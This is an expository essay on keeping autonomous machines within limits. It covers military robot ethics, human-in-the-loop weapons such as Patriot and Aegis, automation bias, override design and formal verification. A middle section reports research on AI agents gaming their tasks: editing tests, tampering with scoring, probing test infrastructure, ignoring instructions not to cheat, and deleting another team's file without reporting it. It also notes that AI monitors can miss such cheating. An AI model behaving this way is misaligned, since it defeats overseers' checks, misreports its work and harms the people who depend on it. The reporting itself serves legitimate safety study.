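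The US Navy's Office of Naval Research paid for a similar comparison. For *Autonomous Military Robotics*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) consulted Wallach and Allen and talked to most of the people in the dispute over armed robots, including Arkin, Canning, Sharkey and Sparrow. Like Arkin, they wanted a robot that broke the laws of war less often than soldiers do, and they set aside whether anyone could build a perfectly ethical one. They thought this was "a low standard to satisfy", though a very important one.

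Lin and colleagues preferred a hybrid of fixed rules and learning because they expected either alone to fail in unforeseen situations. A robot that only follows rules will keep following them even when this leads to a disaster its programmers did not imagine, while one that has only learned from experience has no rule to fall back on when a situation is unlike anything in its past. The hybrid also seemed closer to how people acquire moral skill, since children are told not to hit anyone long before they can judge a difficult case.

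Electric Elves had already produced some evidence for this view, since the version of Friday that worked well combined calculated costs with users' own rules. But the term "hybrid" doesn't specify which part prevails when the two disagree. The rules are only biases if the learned part can overrule them; otherwise they are hard limits, and the robot is as rigid as before in every situation they cover. Hard limits seem better for a weapon, because an unnecessary refusal to fire usually does less harm than an unlawful attack, though soldiers who depend on the weapon for protection may disagree.

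### Training towards written principles

Developers of today's language models build hybrids on a scale that nobody attempted in 2008. They write down how the model should behave, then train it until it mostly does. Anthropic published one such method, *constitutional AI*, in 2022. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. The developers then train it to produce the improved answers directly. Next, a model picks which of two answers better fits the principles. These choices provide a score for *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Other companies use their own documents and methods.

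A planner like Weld and Etzioni's stores a rule and consults it before each step. Training instead changes billions of numbers inside a model to make some responses more likely than others, so there is no stored rule to consult. Anthropic's 2026 constitution includes a few "hard constraints", such as never helping to make biological weapons, which the model is not supposed to weigh against anything else. But training instils even these only as very strong tendencies. A company that wants a limit to hold in every case has to add something outside the model, such as the separate checks now placed between agents and their tools.

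Reinforcement learning can also lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model settles on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. A delivery robot that earns points for parcels marked as delivered may learn to mark them early, and an agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to edit the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent this.

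An agent's choice to cheat can resemble the penalised robot's choice among the three routes. In *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, agents running on GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro played chess and noughts and crosses against a computer opponent. They cheated less when they had a viable alternative, much as the robot avoids the market while the side street is open. Developers who test a model only on tasks with an honest solution may therefore underestimate how much it will cheat, because the pressure to cheat is greatest when no honest solution is available.

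### From 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, began publishing comparable figures. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that they do not end up in training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 software environments and that each model attempts every variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose or crosses a boundary it should have respected.

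One agent had to free space in a store of software components that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Although it had learned a great deal from human writing, it made the same mistake as Weld and Etzioni's softbot.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
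| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The exact order near the top may not mean much. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1. But statistical error can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. A low cheating rate also doesn't mean a model is safe in every other way. When Gray Swan tested whether outsiders could hijack an agent with instructions hidden in the material it reads, Google's newest models were among the most resistant. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers,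 so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

The best rate, 0.8 per cent, is impressive for a method that makes cheating less likely but doesn't rule it out. It still means that agents cheated in one run in 125. A company whose agents complete 10,000 tasks a day could expect about 80 cases of cheating a day if its tasks resembled Gray Swan's.

The rate of cheating also depends on the test conditions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, and varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work. When the shared record was empty and the agents knew that anything passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated. When they saw that an AI reviewer had rejected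 it, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A model that behaves well alone may therefore behave badly in a team, which is how companies increasingly use these systems.

An instruction not to cheat works as a further bias. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks each under three sets of instructions. The strictest set used a few sentences to list the forbidden behaviour and warn that cheating meant automatic failure, and the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under these instructions, and four cheated more when told not to. Some of the remaining cheating also changed form, as the models searched the web less for published answers and probed the test's infrastructure more.

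These models sometimes break a rule they have understood, like the delivery robot if it registered the penalty for going through the market and went through anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out, and that Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that cited an instruction in their reasoning while disobeying it.

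The measured rates of cheating may be too low. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used another AI model to look for cheating in its own tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the figures as lower bounds because that model may miss some cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both human inspectors and AI judges potentially unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the planted loopholes.

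According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. A purchaser can use such a score much as an insurer uses an accident rate. One failure in 125 may be acceptable for sorting invoices, where a clerk can correct the mistake the next morning. For deleting the only copy of a file or releasing a bomb, the owner needs a safeguard that does not depend on the model's tendencies, most obviously a person who must approve the action first.

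## Human approval, supervision and override

A person who must approve each action can reject the software's mistakes, but only with enough time and information to notice them. By 2008 armed forces had decades of experience with such arrangements, some of it discouraging. Trained crews had shot down friendly and civilian aircraft that they could have spared by doing nothing.

### Ten levels, and four settings on a warship

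Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and William Verplank published the standard scale of automation in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing. The person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
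| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

Up to level 5, a human is in the loop. At level 6, a human is *on* the loop, meaning the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Level 7 also counts as on the loop if the action lasts long enough for somebody to interrupt it.

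If an operator does not respond because they are busy, confused or unconscious, the system does not act at level 5 but does at level 6. Friday, the office assistant, moved from level 5 to level 6 when its designers added the five-minute limit. It then cancelled the group's research meeting because nobody had answered in time.

A single machine can work at several levels. Paul Scharre, in his book *Army of None* (2018), described four settings for the Aegis combat system:

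- *Manual* gives the crew the most direct control.
- *Semi-Auto* has the computer work out how to hit the target, while a person decides whether to fire.
- *Auto SM* automates more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship.
- *Auto-Special* fires at anything that meets conditions set by the crew, unless somebody intervenes.

Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a human in the loop, and only Auto-Special does not. In Auto-Special, people exercise judgement earlier, when they write the conditions. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) listed a different set of four modes, including a "Casualty" mode in which the system does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit. Outsiders therefore have trouble establishing even basic facts about how much control a crew has.

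### Seconds, operators and radio links

Approval takes time. Suppose a missile skims the sea at twice the speed of sound, about 680 metres a second. Because the Earth curves, a ship's radar might first detect it 28 kilometres away, which leaves 41 seconds. If the crew need 15 seconds to identify it and an interceptor needs 20 to reach it, they have six seconds to decide whether to fire. That might be enough time to deal with one missile, but they couldn't make the decision for ten arriving together.

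Approval also takes people. Canning complained that it tied an operator to each armed machine, but later evidence suggests that one person can supervise several if the machines mostly run themselves. In a study published in 2007, Mary Cummings, who ran a laboratory at MIT, and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel each monitor 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and send them to new targets as these appeared. Performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly at 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that people start to do badly once they are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

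At 12 machines each, five operators could supervise Canning's fifty robots. But the figure of 12 comes from missiles that needed only an occasional new target. If several robots meet possible enemies at once and each needs approval to shoot, some will have to wait.

Finally, the machine needs a link to its operator. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) gives the example of LOCAAS, a small weapon that could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders worried that it might attack the wrong target, especially on long searches over large areas. A data link would have let an operator check each target, but it would also have raised the price and given an enemy a link to attack, and the Pentagon never fielded the weapon.

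Designers must also decide what a drone does when its radio link to the operator fails. If it flies home, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the radio, but if it carries on alone, jamming removes human supervision. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, 2011) listed disrupted communications and the slowness of human decisions among the pressures towards autonomy. Jamming later had this effect in the war in Ukraine, where it encouraged both sides to develop drones that can finish an attack without a pilot.

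### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A person could have prevented either launch.

On 23 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew believed that it was coming for them. They had about a minute. They fired, and killed both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry's findings in 2004, and they describe several faults that coincided:

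- The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the Tornado's flight path fitted them.
- The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, probably because its equipment had failed.
- The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the air traffic that other units had.
- The crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms.

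This crew was fully in the loop, in the level 5 sense, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the machine that had misidentified it. Without another source of information, their approval could not be much of a check.

The day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery's radar after the plane's instruments identified it as a threat. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. By Scharre's account, the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer told a battery to bring its launchers to "ready", meaning only that the crew should prepare. But the battery was set to fire automatically, so it launched once the launchers were ready. The people were on the loop, but they were mistaken about which setting the system was in.

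The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot in January 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attack that the designers had planned for, but in practice Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

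Two of the eleven targets in those engagements were friendly, even though only two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, a rate of about one in 20,000 that would look excellent in a test of accuracy. When almost everything in the sky is harmless, even very rare errors make up a large share of the attacks.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training accordingly. The training is essential. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argued that crews could not supervise the system properly without expertise in how it made decisions. An army that buys automation to spend less on skilled people will be tempted not to pay for that training.

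### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, warned it by radio, received no answer and fired two missiles with the captain's permission.

The navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded. Crew members had called out that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the recording showed it climbing steadily. The mistaken identity seems to have begun when an operator picked up a military signal, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. The crew then fitted new information to the story they already believed, which investigators called "scenario fulfillment".

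Both sides of the argument over autonomous weapons cite the case. Arkin, one of Marchant's co-authors, used it to argue that a robot could avoid such distortions. Work attributes the attack to the mental overload of the ship's commanders, who faced several threats at once, and suggests that better automation for combining data might have prevented it. Singer instead presented it as a case of people deferring to a computer, since nobody in the command crew challenged the identification of the aircraft as a fighter.

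Singer's reading fits the recorded data less well, because the crew got the altitude wrong even though the computer's figure was correct. But Aegis might still have shot down the airliner if it had been operating alone. Given the false signal and a rule to fire on approaching F-14s, it might have launched sooner. The clearest lesson comes from the ship's large screens, which did not show altitude beside an aircraft's symbol, so somebody had to read it from a smaller display and call it out in the middle of a battle.

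### Agreeing with the computer

In 2004 Cummings cited Patriot and the Vincennes in warning designers of military software about *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. The clearest measurements of this bias came from an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999.

Researchers gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half the students had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention. These students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. The researchers arranged for the aid sometimes to give no alert when a gauge showed a problem, and sometimes to recommend an action that the gauges showed to be wrong.

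Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the problems it did not flag, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same problems. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the correct reading was in front of them.

Unlike a missile crew, the students in the laboratory risked nothing by being wrong. But their job was easier in one respect, because they had a second source of information that they knew to be perfect, and the Patriot crew did not. Trusting an aid that is nearly always right is also usually sensible, which makes the habit hard to train away. An operator who has approved 500 correct recommendations has little reason to study the next one closely, and a supervisor who counts delays will probably reward the operator for approving it quickly.

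Designers can reduce the problem by asking for approval less often, so that each request gets attention, or by making the operator look at the evidence before seeing the recommendation. But fewer requests mean more unsupervised actions, and delaying the recommendation loses much of the speed the computer was supposed to provide.

### An operator who should not be obeyed

An override is a person's power to cancel a system's decision or to switch off one of its limits. People may fail to use it when they should, or use it when they should not. Concern about the second danger led the Royal Academy of Engineering to ask whether some systems should have no human shut-off.

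In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet over the Alps. The plane hit a mountain, and all 150 people aboard died. A flight computer that blocked the descent would have saved them. But blocking a descent could be fatal if the computer's map or altimeter were wrong, and then the pilots would need to overrule it.

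In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Alan Wagner and Brittany Duncan distinguish two kinds of override for armed robots and treat them very differently. An operator may stop an attack that the ethical governor has permitted, or permit one that the governor has blocked.

| Governor's decision | Operator's action | Result | What the operator must do first |
|---|---|---|---|
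| Do not fire | None | Robot cannot fire | Nothing |
| Do not fire | Override | Robot can fire | Review and accept each violated rule, with a second person's authorisation |
| Fire | None | Robot can fire | Nothing |
| Fire | Override | Robot cannot fire | Nothing. The stop is immediate |

Two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must send separate coded authorisations to permit a blocked attack. The system shows each rule the attack would break, with an explanation, and the operator must tick off each one. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and to "International Authorities". From that point, Arkin and colleagues regard the robot as an extension of the soldier rather than as autonomous, and the soldier accepts all responsibility for what it does.

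This asymmetry is sensible for most missions, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken attack. But if somebody panics and stops a robot that is protecting troops under fire, the troops may die. Two keys protect against one reckless person, but offer little protection when the operator and his superior want the same unlawful attack. Arkin and colleagues themselves thought it might be wise to leave out the power to permit blocked attacks, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". An army also seems unlikely to agree to send foreign officials an automatic report of its own possible war crimes.

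The same design includes a *responsibility advisor*, which makes the operator accept responsibility before the mission begins. It works in five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, military number and date of last training, and the system checks that this person may run the mission.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The system shows, one at a time, each obligation to use lethal force, with an explanation and related cases from the news. The operator must accept each one.
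4. It does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
5. The operator types his or her name to accept responsibility, and the rules pass to the governor.

Arkin and colleagues built part of this and tried it on two scenarios taken from real events. One was based on a 2006 news report that American forces had declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The other came from a video in which an Apache helicopter's crew shot three men planting a bomb and was then told to kill the one who was only wounded. In each case the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions.

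But one of the experimenters played the user, so the trial showed only that the correct text appeared, not whether reading it would change soldiers' decisions. Some soldiers would probably not read it. The advisor does leave a useful record of who authorised what, which may make a commander more careful. However, someone who signs at base has no control over what the robot recognises or misreads hours later, which is why some philosophers saw a "responsibility gap" that no form could close.

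### Three laws for the people in charge

Robin Murphy and David Woods thought that discussions of robot safety put too much of the burden on the robot. In the summer of 2009 they proposed three replacements for Asimov's laws:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it, taken together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles.
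3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it allows a smooth transfer of control and does not conflict with the other two laws.

Murphy and Woods's first law puts the duty on whoever deploys the robot. They wanted robots to carry recorders like an aircraft's black box, and users to have safety plans and checklists. They complained that robots often had no built-in response to a lost signal, such as stopping or returning home, even though signal loss was a well-known problem. They also described research groups that preferred to apologise afterwards rather than seek permission beforehand. In 1995 a university team driving a robotic car across the United States had to stop in Kansas because it had not obtained all the permits.

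The second law fills a gap in Asimov's, which did not specify whose orders come first. A robot might ignore a hacker and ask a junior employee to have a supervisor confirm an unusual instruction. This also partly answers the Academy's question, since a system can have a shut-off that works only for certain people. The system then has to recognise those people reliably, even in an emergency when the right person may be absent or injured.

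In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods explained the third law with the example of a robot at a ledge. The robot should normally refuse to drive off the ledge, but sometimes a person needs it to, and then control has to pass smoothly to that person. The law also allows for moments when the human must not have full control. Some aircraft already prevented pilots from overriding certain automatic protections when there was too little time to react. Murphy and Woods wanted designers to work out these situations in advance and make them part of each person's role.

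An accident that June had shown the danger of a sudden handover. Ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had to fly by hand, at night, with unreliable speed readings. They put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard. The pilots had full authority over the aircraft throughout, but they did not understand its condition when they had to take over.

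To hand control to a person well, a machine has to detect early that it is reaching its limits and explain the situation to someone whose attention may have been elsewhere. Murphy and Woods accepted the irony that this requires a more capable machine. However, their laws included no means of enforcement, and "the highest standards" mean little for a new kind of robot when no standards for it exist yet.

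### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon set out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once activated. It required designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

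This phrase does not mean that a person must approve or at least supervise every attack, though many people have read it that way. The directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without further human intervention, which would make no sense if it prohibited them. Work, who was deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, also says that the directive does not require a human in the loop or on it. The Pentagon itself encouraged the mistaken reading in June 2026, when it said in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

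What the directive requires therefore depends mostly on the meaning of "appropriate". At United Nations talks in 2018 the US government called it a flexible term and said that judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon need not mean manual control of it. There is a reasonable case for flexibility, because the amount of judgement needed depends on the weapon and where it is used. The CAPTOR mine chose its own targets after the navy had laid it, but only among submarines in deep water, so people could exercise quite a lot of judgement by deciding where to put it. The same amount would be far too little for a robot with a rifle in a town. But the directive provides no measure of adequate judgement, so the Pentagon decides each case for itself.

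The rules on controls are more definite. In the 2023 version, the Department of Defense requires a weapon's interface to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. An interface that met this standard might have warned the Patriot officer in 2003 that "ready" would cause the system to fire. An inspector can test this requirement by asking trained operators at the screen what will happen next.

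The 2023 revision kept the directive's central phrase. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's own account, described the core of the policy as unchanged. The revision applied only to weapon systems, so it does not cover a separate program that recommends targets to a human officer, although the experiments on automation bias suggest that the officer may do little more than agree.

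Congress has tried to address that omission. The House version of the 2026 defence bill would require guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. An earlier defence act already requires the Pentagon to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 to Congress, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

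In June 2026, a week after the presidential memorandum ordered the directive updated within 90 days, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried revision could weaken testing or commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Gallego (2026) was particularly worried about friendly fire and about enemies manipulating a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally would close its bases to American forces.

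Other senators wanted to put more of the policy into law. On 8 June, Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which includes design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons. A Senate panel later approved a bill that would spell out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" involve, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill covers supervision, the ability to end an attack, manual control and record-keeping. These provisions would give inspectors something to check, but they would not ensure that the supervisor has time to think or independent information about the target.

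The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no revised directive seems to have become public by early December. By then the Pentagon was planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want it operating by 1 October 2027, with a mission to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and in large numbers. As the command fields more machines, it will be harder to give each one an operator who has time to question its decisions.

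## Testing and proving that a limit holds

If operators have no time to question a machine's decisions, someone has to establish beforehand that it will keep to its limits. Engineers can test the machine by running it and counting its failures, or they can prove mathematically that a failure cannot happen. The AAAI panel had asked for more research on verification, and some of its contemporaries doubted that either method would remain adequate as the machines advanced.

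### Programs too large for one person to know

Lin and colleagues thought it was outdated to believe that robots do only what people program them to do. The belief dated from a time when one person could write and understand a whole program. By 2008, teams were writing programs with millions of lines of code, and no one on the team knew the whole program. Nobody could be certain what a given command would do, because parts of the program might interact in ways that nobody had tested.

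Learning made a robot's behaviour even harder to predict. Designers let a robot learn because they cannot foresee every situation it will meet. Lin and colleagues argued that if designers could predict what the robot would learn, they would program it that way instead. Marchant and colleagues, who included Lin, repeated both points almost word for word in 2011.

Lin and colleagues also pointed to the blackout of 2003, when a fallen tree set off a chain of automatic shutdowns that cut power to tens of millions of people in the eastern United States and Canada. The shutdowns left practically no time for anyone to intervene, and Lin and colleagues feared that fast armed machines could cause something similar. They expected people to learn what mistakes the first autonomous robots would make only after those mistakes had happened.

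Nobody can predict everything an autonomous system will do, but proving that a limit holds requires much less than that. Nobody can predict how a game of chess will go, for example, yet a bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one. Similarly, an engineer who does not know which route a robot will learn through a warehouse may still be able to prove that it will never leave the building.

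### The gun at Lohatla

The most common example of an unpredictable machine was a semi-autonomous anti-aircraft gun that killed nine soldiers at Lohatla, a South African army training centre, on 12 October 2007. Lin and colleagues, who put the number of wounded at 14, cited the accident as a failure of military robotics, and Marchant and colleagues discussed it under the heading "Complexity and Unpredictability". Both relied on a news story from the week after the accident, when the army was investigating a possible software glitch, according to ITWeb.

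Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). It was the soldiers' first day of training with live ammunition, and technicians had just repaired one of the guns. According to Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008), when that gun fired, its mount swung 90 degrees to the left and it shot eight shells in two seconds. The defence minister had told parliament that the burst lasted an eighth of a second, but even two seconds would have been too short for anyone to reach a switch.

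A board of inquiry reported its findings in January 2008, and they had little to do with software. *Lekota: Lohatla deaths were an accident* (Semono, 2008) reports that a connection had broken between the selector lever for the gun's hand motor and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The final count of the injured was 15.

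The inquiry and the police also ruled out negligence. Richard Young, a defence IT expert whom Engelbrecht interviewed, disagreed. He believed the gun's end-stops, which keep it from turning outside a set arc and cut its power if it starts to, had not been in place. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because the army did not release the full report. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, an opposition party was still demanding its release after a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed it was complete.

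Lin and colleagues cited the accident when the board's findings had been public for almost eleven months. On the published evidence, it is a poor example of software complexity, but it does show what a proof about software leaves out. Engineers could have proved that the gun's program never aimed outside its arc, and the gun would still have turned when the part broke. A metal end-stop is a hard limit that a mechanic can test by pushing the barrel against it.

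### Checking a machine again after it learns

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), by Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory, addressed the problem of learning in answer to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms. Gordon used *model checking*, in which a program searches every state a system can reach to determine whether a given property always holds, and produces a counterexample if it doesn't. A model checker had already found an error in a system meant to steady buildings during earthquakes. The error would have made the shaking worse.

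Gordon's example is a mission to another planet. One rover collects samples and hands them to a second rover, which carries them to a lander, which transmits data to Earth. The designers want two properties:

- *Never:* the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting.
- *Eventually:* whenever the first rover hands over samples, the lander sooner or later receives a delivery.

Each rover's plan has two states and the lander's has three, so the mission has only 12 combinations of states. Even so, Gordon expected that most readers could not tell from the diagrams whether the plans satisfied the two properties. She used a model checker to confirm that they did.

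The machines then learn, which changes their plans. Gordon proved which changes are safe, meaning that any property that held before will still hold afterwards, with no new check:

| Change to a single plan | "Never" properties | "Eventually" properties |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an action, or a move from one state to another | Safe | Safe |
| Redirect an action so that the plan stays where it is, or makes a move it could already make from there | Safe | Check again |
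| Add an action or a move | Check again | Check again |

Removing an action is safe because every remaining sequence of actions was in the old plan, and all of those obeyed the rule. If the lander's transmitter breaks, for example, the lander can delete "transmit" from its plan without a new check. Redirecting an action makes no new action reachable, so it cannot cause a forbidden one, but it may trap the machine in a loop where it never does what it was eventually supposed to do. An added action could itself be forbidden.

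If each machine keeps its own plan, removing options is the only change that remains safe, because a change that is harmless in one plan can allow a new combination of actions across the group. The safety of removal supports the one-way design of Arkin's guilt mechanism, which can only switch weapons off during a mission. But Gordon noted that the learner must also check that its plan is still useful, because a plan can satisfy every rule by permitting nothing.

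For the other changes, she looked for ways to avoid repeating the whole search. If learning has altered one action in one state, the new search can start from that state. If the machine has only added an action to a move it could already make, checking a "never" property takes little more than checking whether the new action is itself forbidden. For an "eventually" property, the quick test is whether the new action would trigger a new duty to respond, and whether it could replace a response that the old plan relied on.

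Gordon tried the quick test on random plans for three agents with 45 states each, or 91,125 combinations. A full check of an "eventually" property took 48 minutes on average, while the quick test took six millionths of a second, about half a billion times faster. The quick test cannot approve an unsafe change, but half of its verdicts on these plans were false alarms. This did not worry Gordon much, because an agent could test many other changes in the time one full check takes. That is reasonable for a rover with many ways to improve, but less so for one with a problem that only one change would solve.

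Her plans included no probabilities or deadlines, so "eventually" might mean in a hundred years. They also had to be small enough to write as a table of states. Today's language models have no such table, and nobody can tell by looking inside a retrained model whether training has only removed actions, so developers have to test it again.

### A simple controller in reserve

When engineers can't verify a complex program, they can put a simple one beside it and verify the simple one. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, called this "using simplicity to control complexity", and the standard design is known as *Simplex*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct.

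1. The fast program gets the list first. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any.
2. The same component checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting.
3. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The answer is always correct, whoever wrote the fast program, and even if the "fast program" is a person.

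Vehicles are harder to protect, because a computer often can't tell whether a steering command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still rescue the vehicle after the command, which is easier. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it breaks no safety rule, and *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the system safe from that state onward. A decision module watches the complex controller and switches to the simple one before the system leaves the recoverable states.

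Suppose a driverless van is heading for a wall at 10 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2b, where *v* is the speed and *b* the braking rate, which gives 10 metres. At 9 metres from the wall the van has not hit anything, so its state is admissible, but it can no longer stop in time, so the state is not recoverable. The decision module must also allow for delay. If it checks ten times a second and the van can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the van could travel another metre and reach 10.2 metres a second before the next check. It would then need 10.4 metres to stop, so the module must start braking at about 11.4 metres. At any greater distance the complex controller can issue any command, so this limit reduces the van's usefulness very little.

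Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses methods Boeing developed for the 747 and had relied on for more than 25 years. Sha also applied the idea to people. If a hospital patient can press a button for more morphine, the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) likewise includes human pilots and neural networks among the controllers that such a design can supervise.

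The design shifts verification to the simple controller, the decision module and the switch between them. Sha required proof that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt these parts, that they always run on time, and that they work correctly despite the faults the designers have allowed for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original version guards only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system failure also stops the simple controller, nothing protects the vehicle. Sha's group was already working on putting the simple controller on a separate chip to avoid this.

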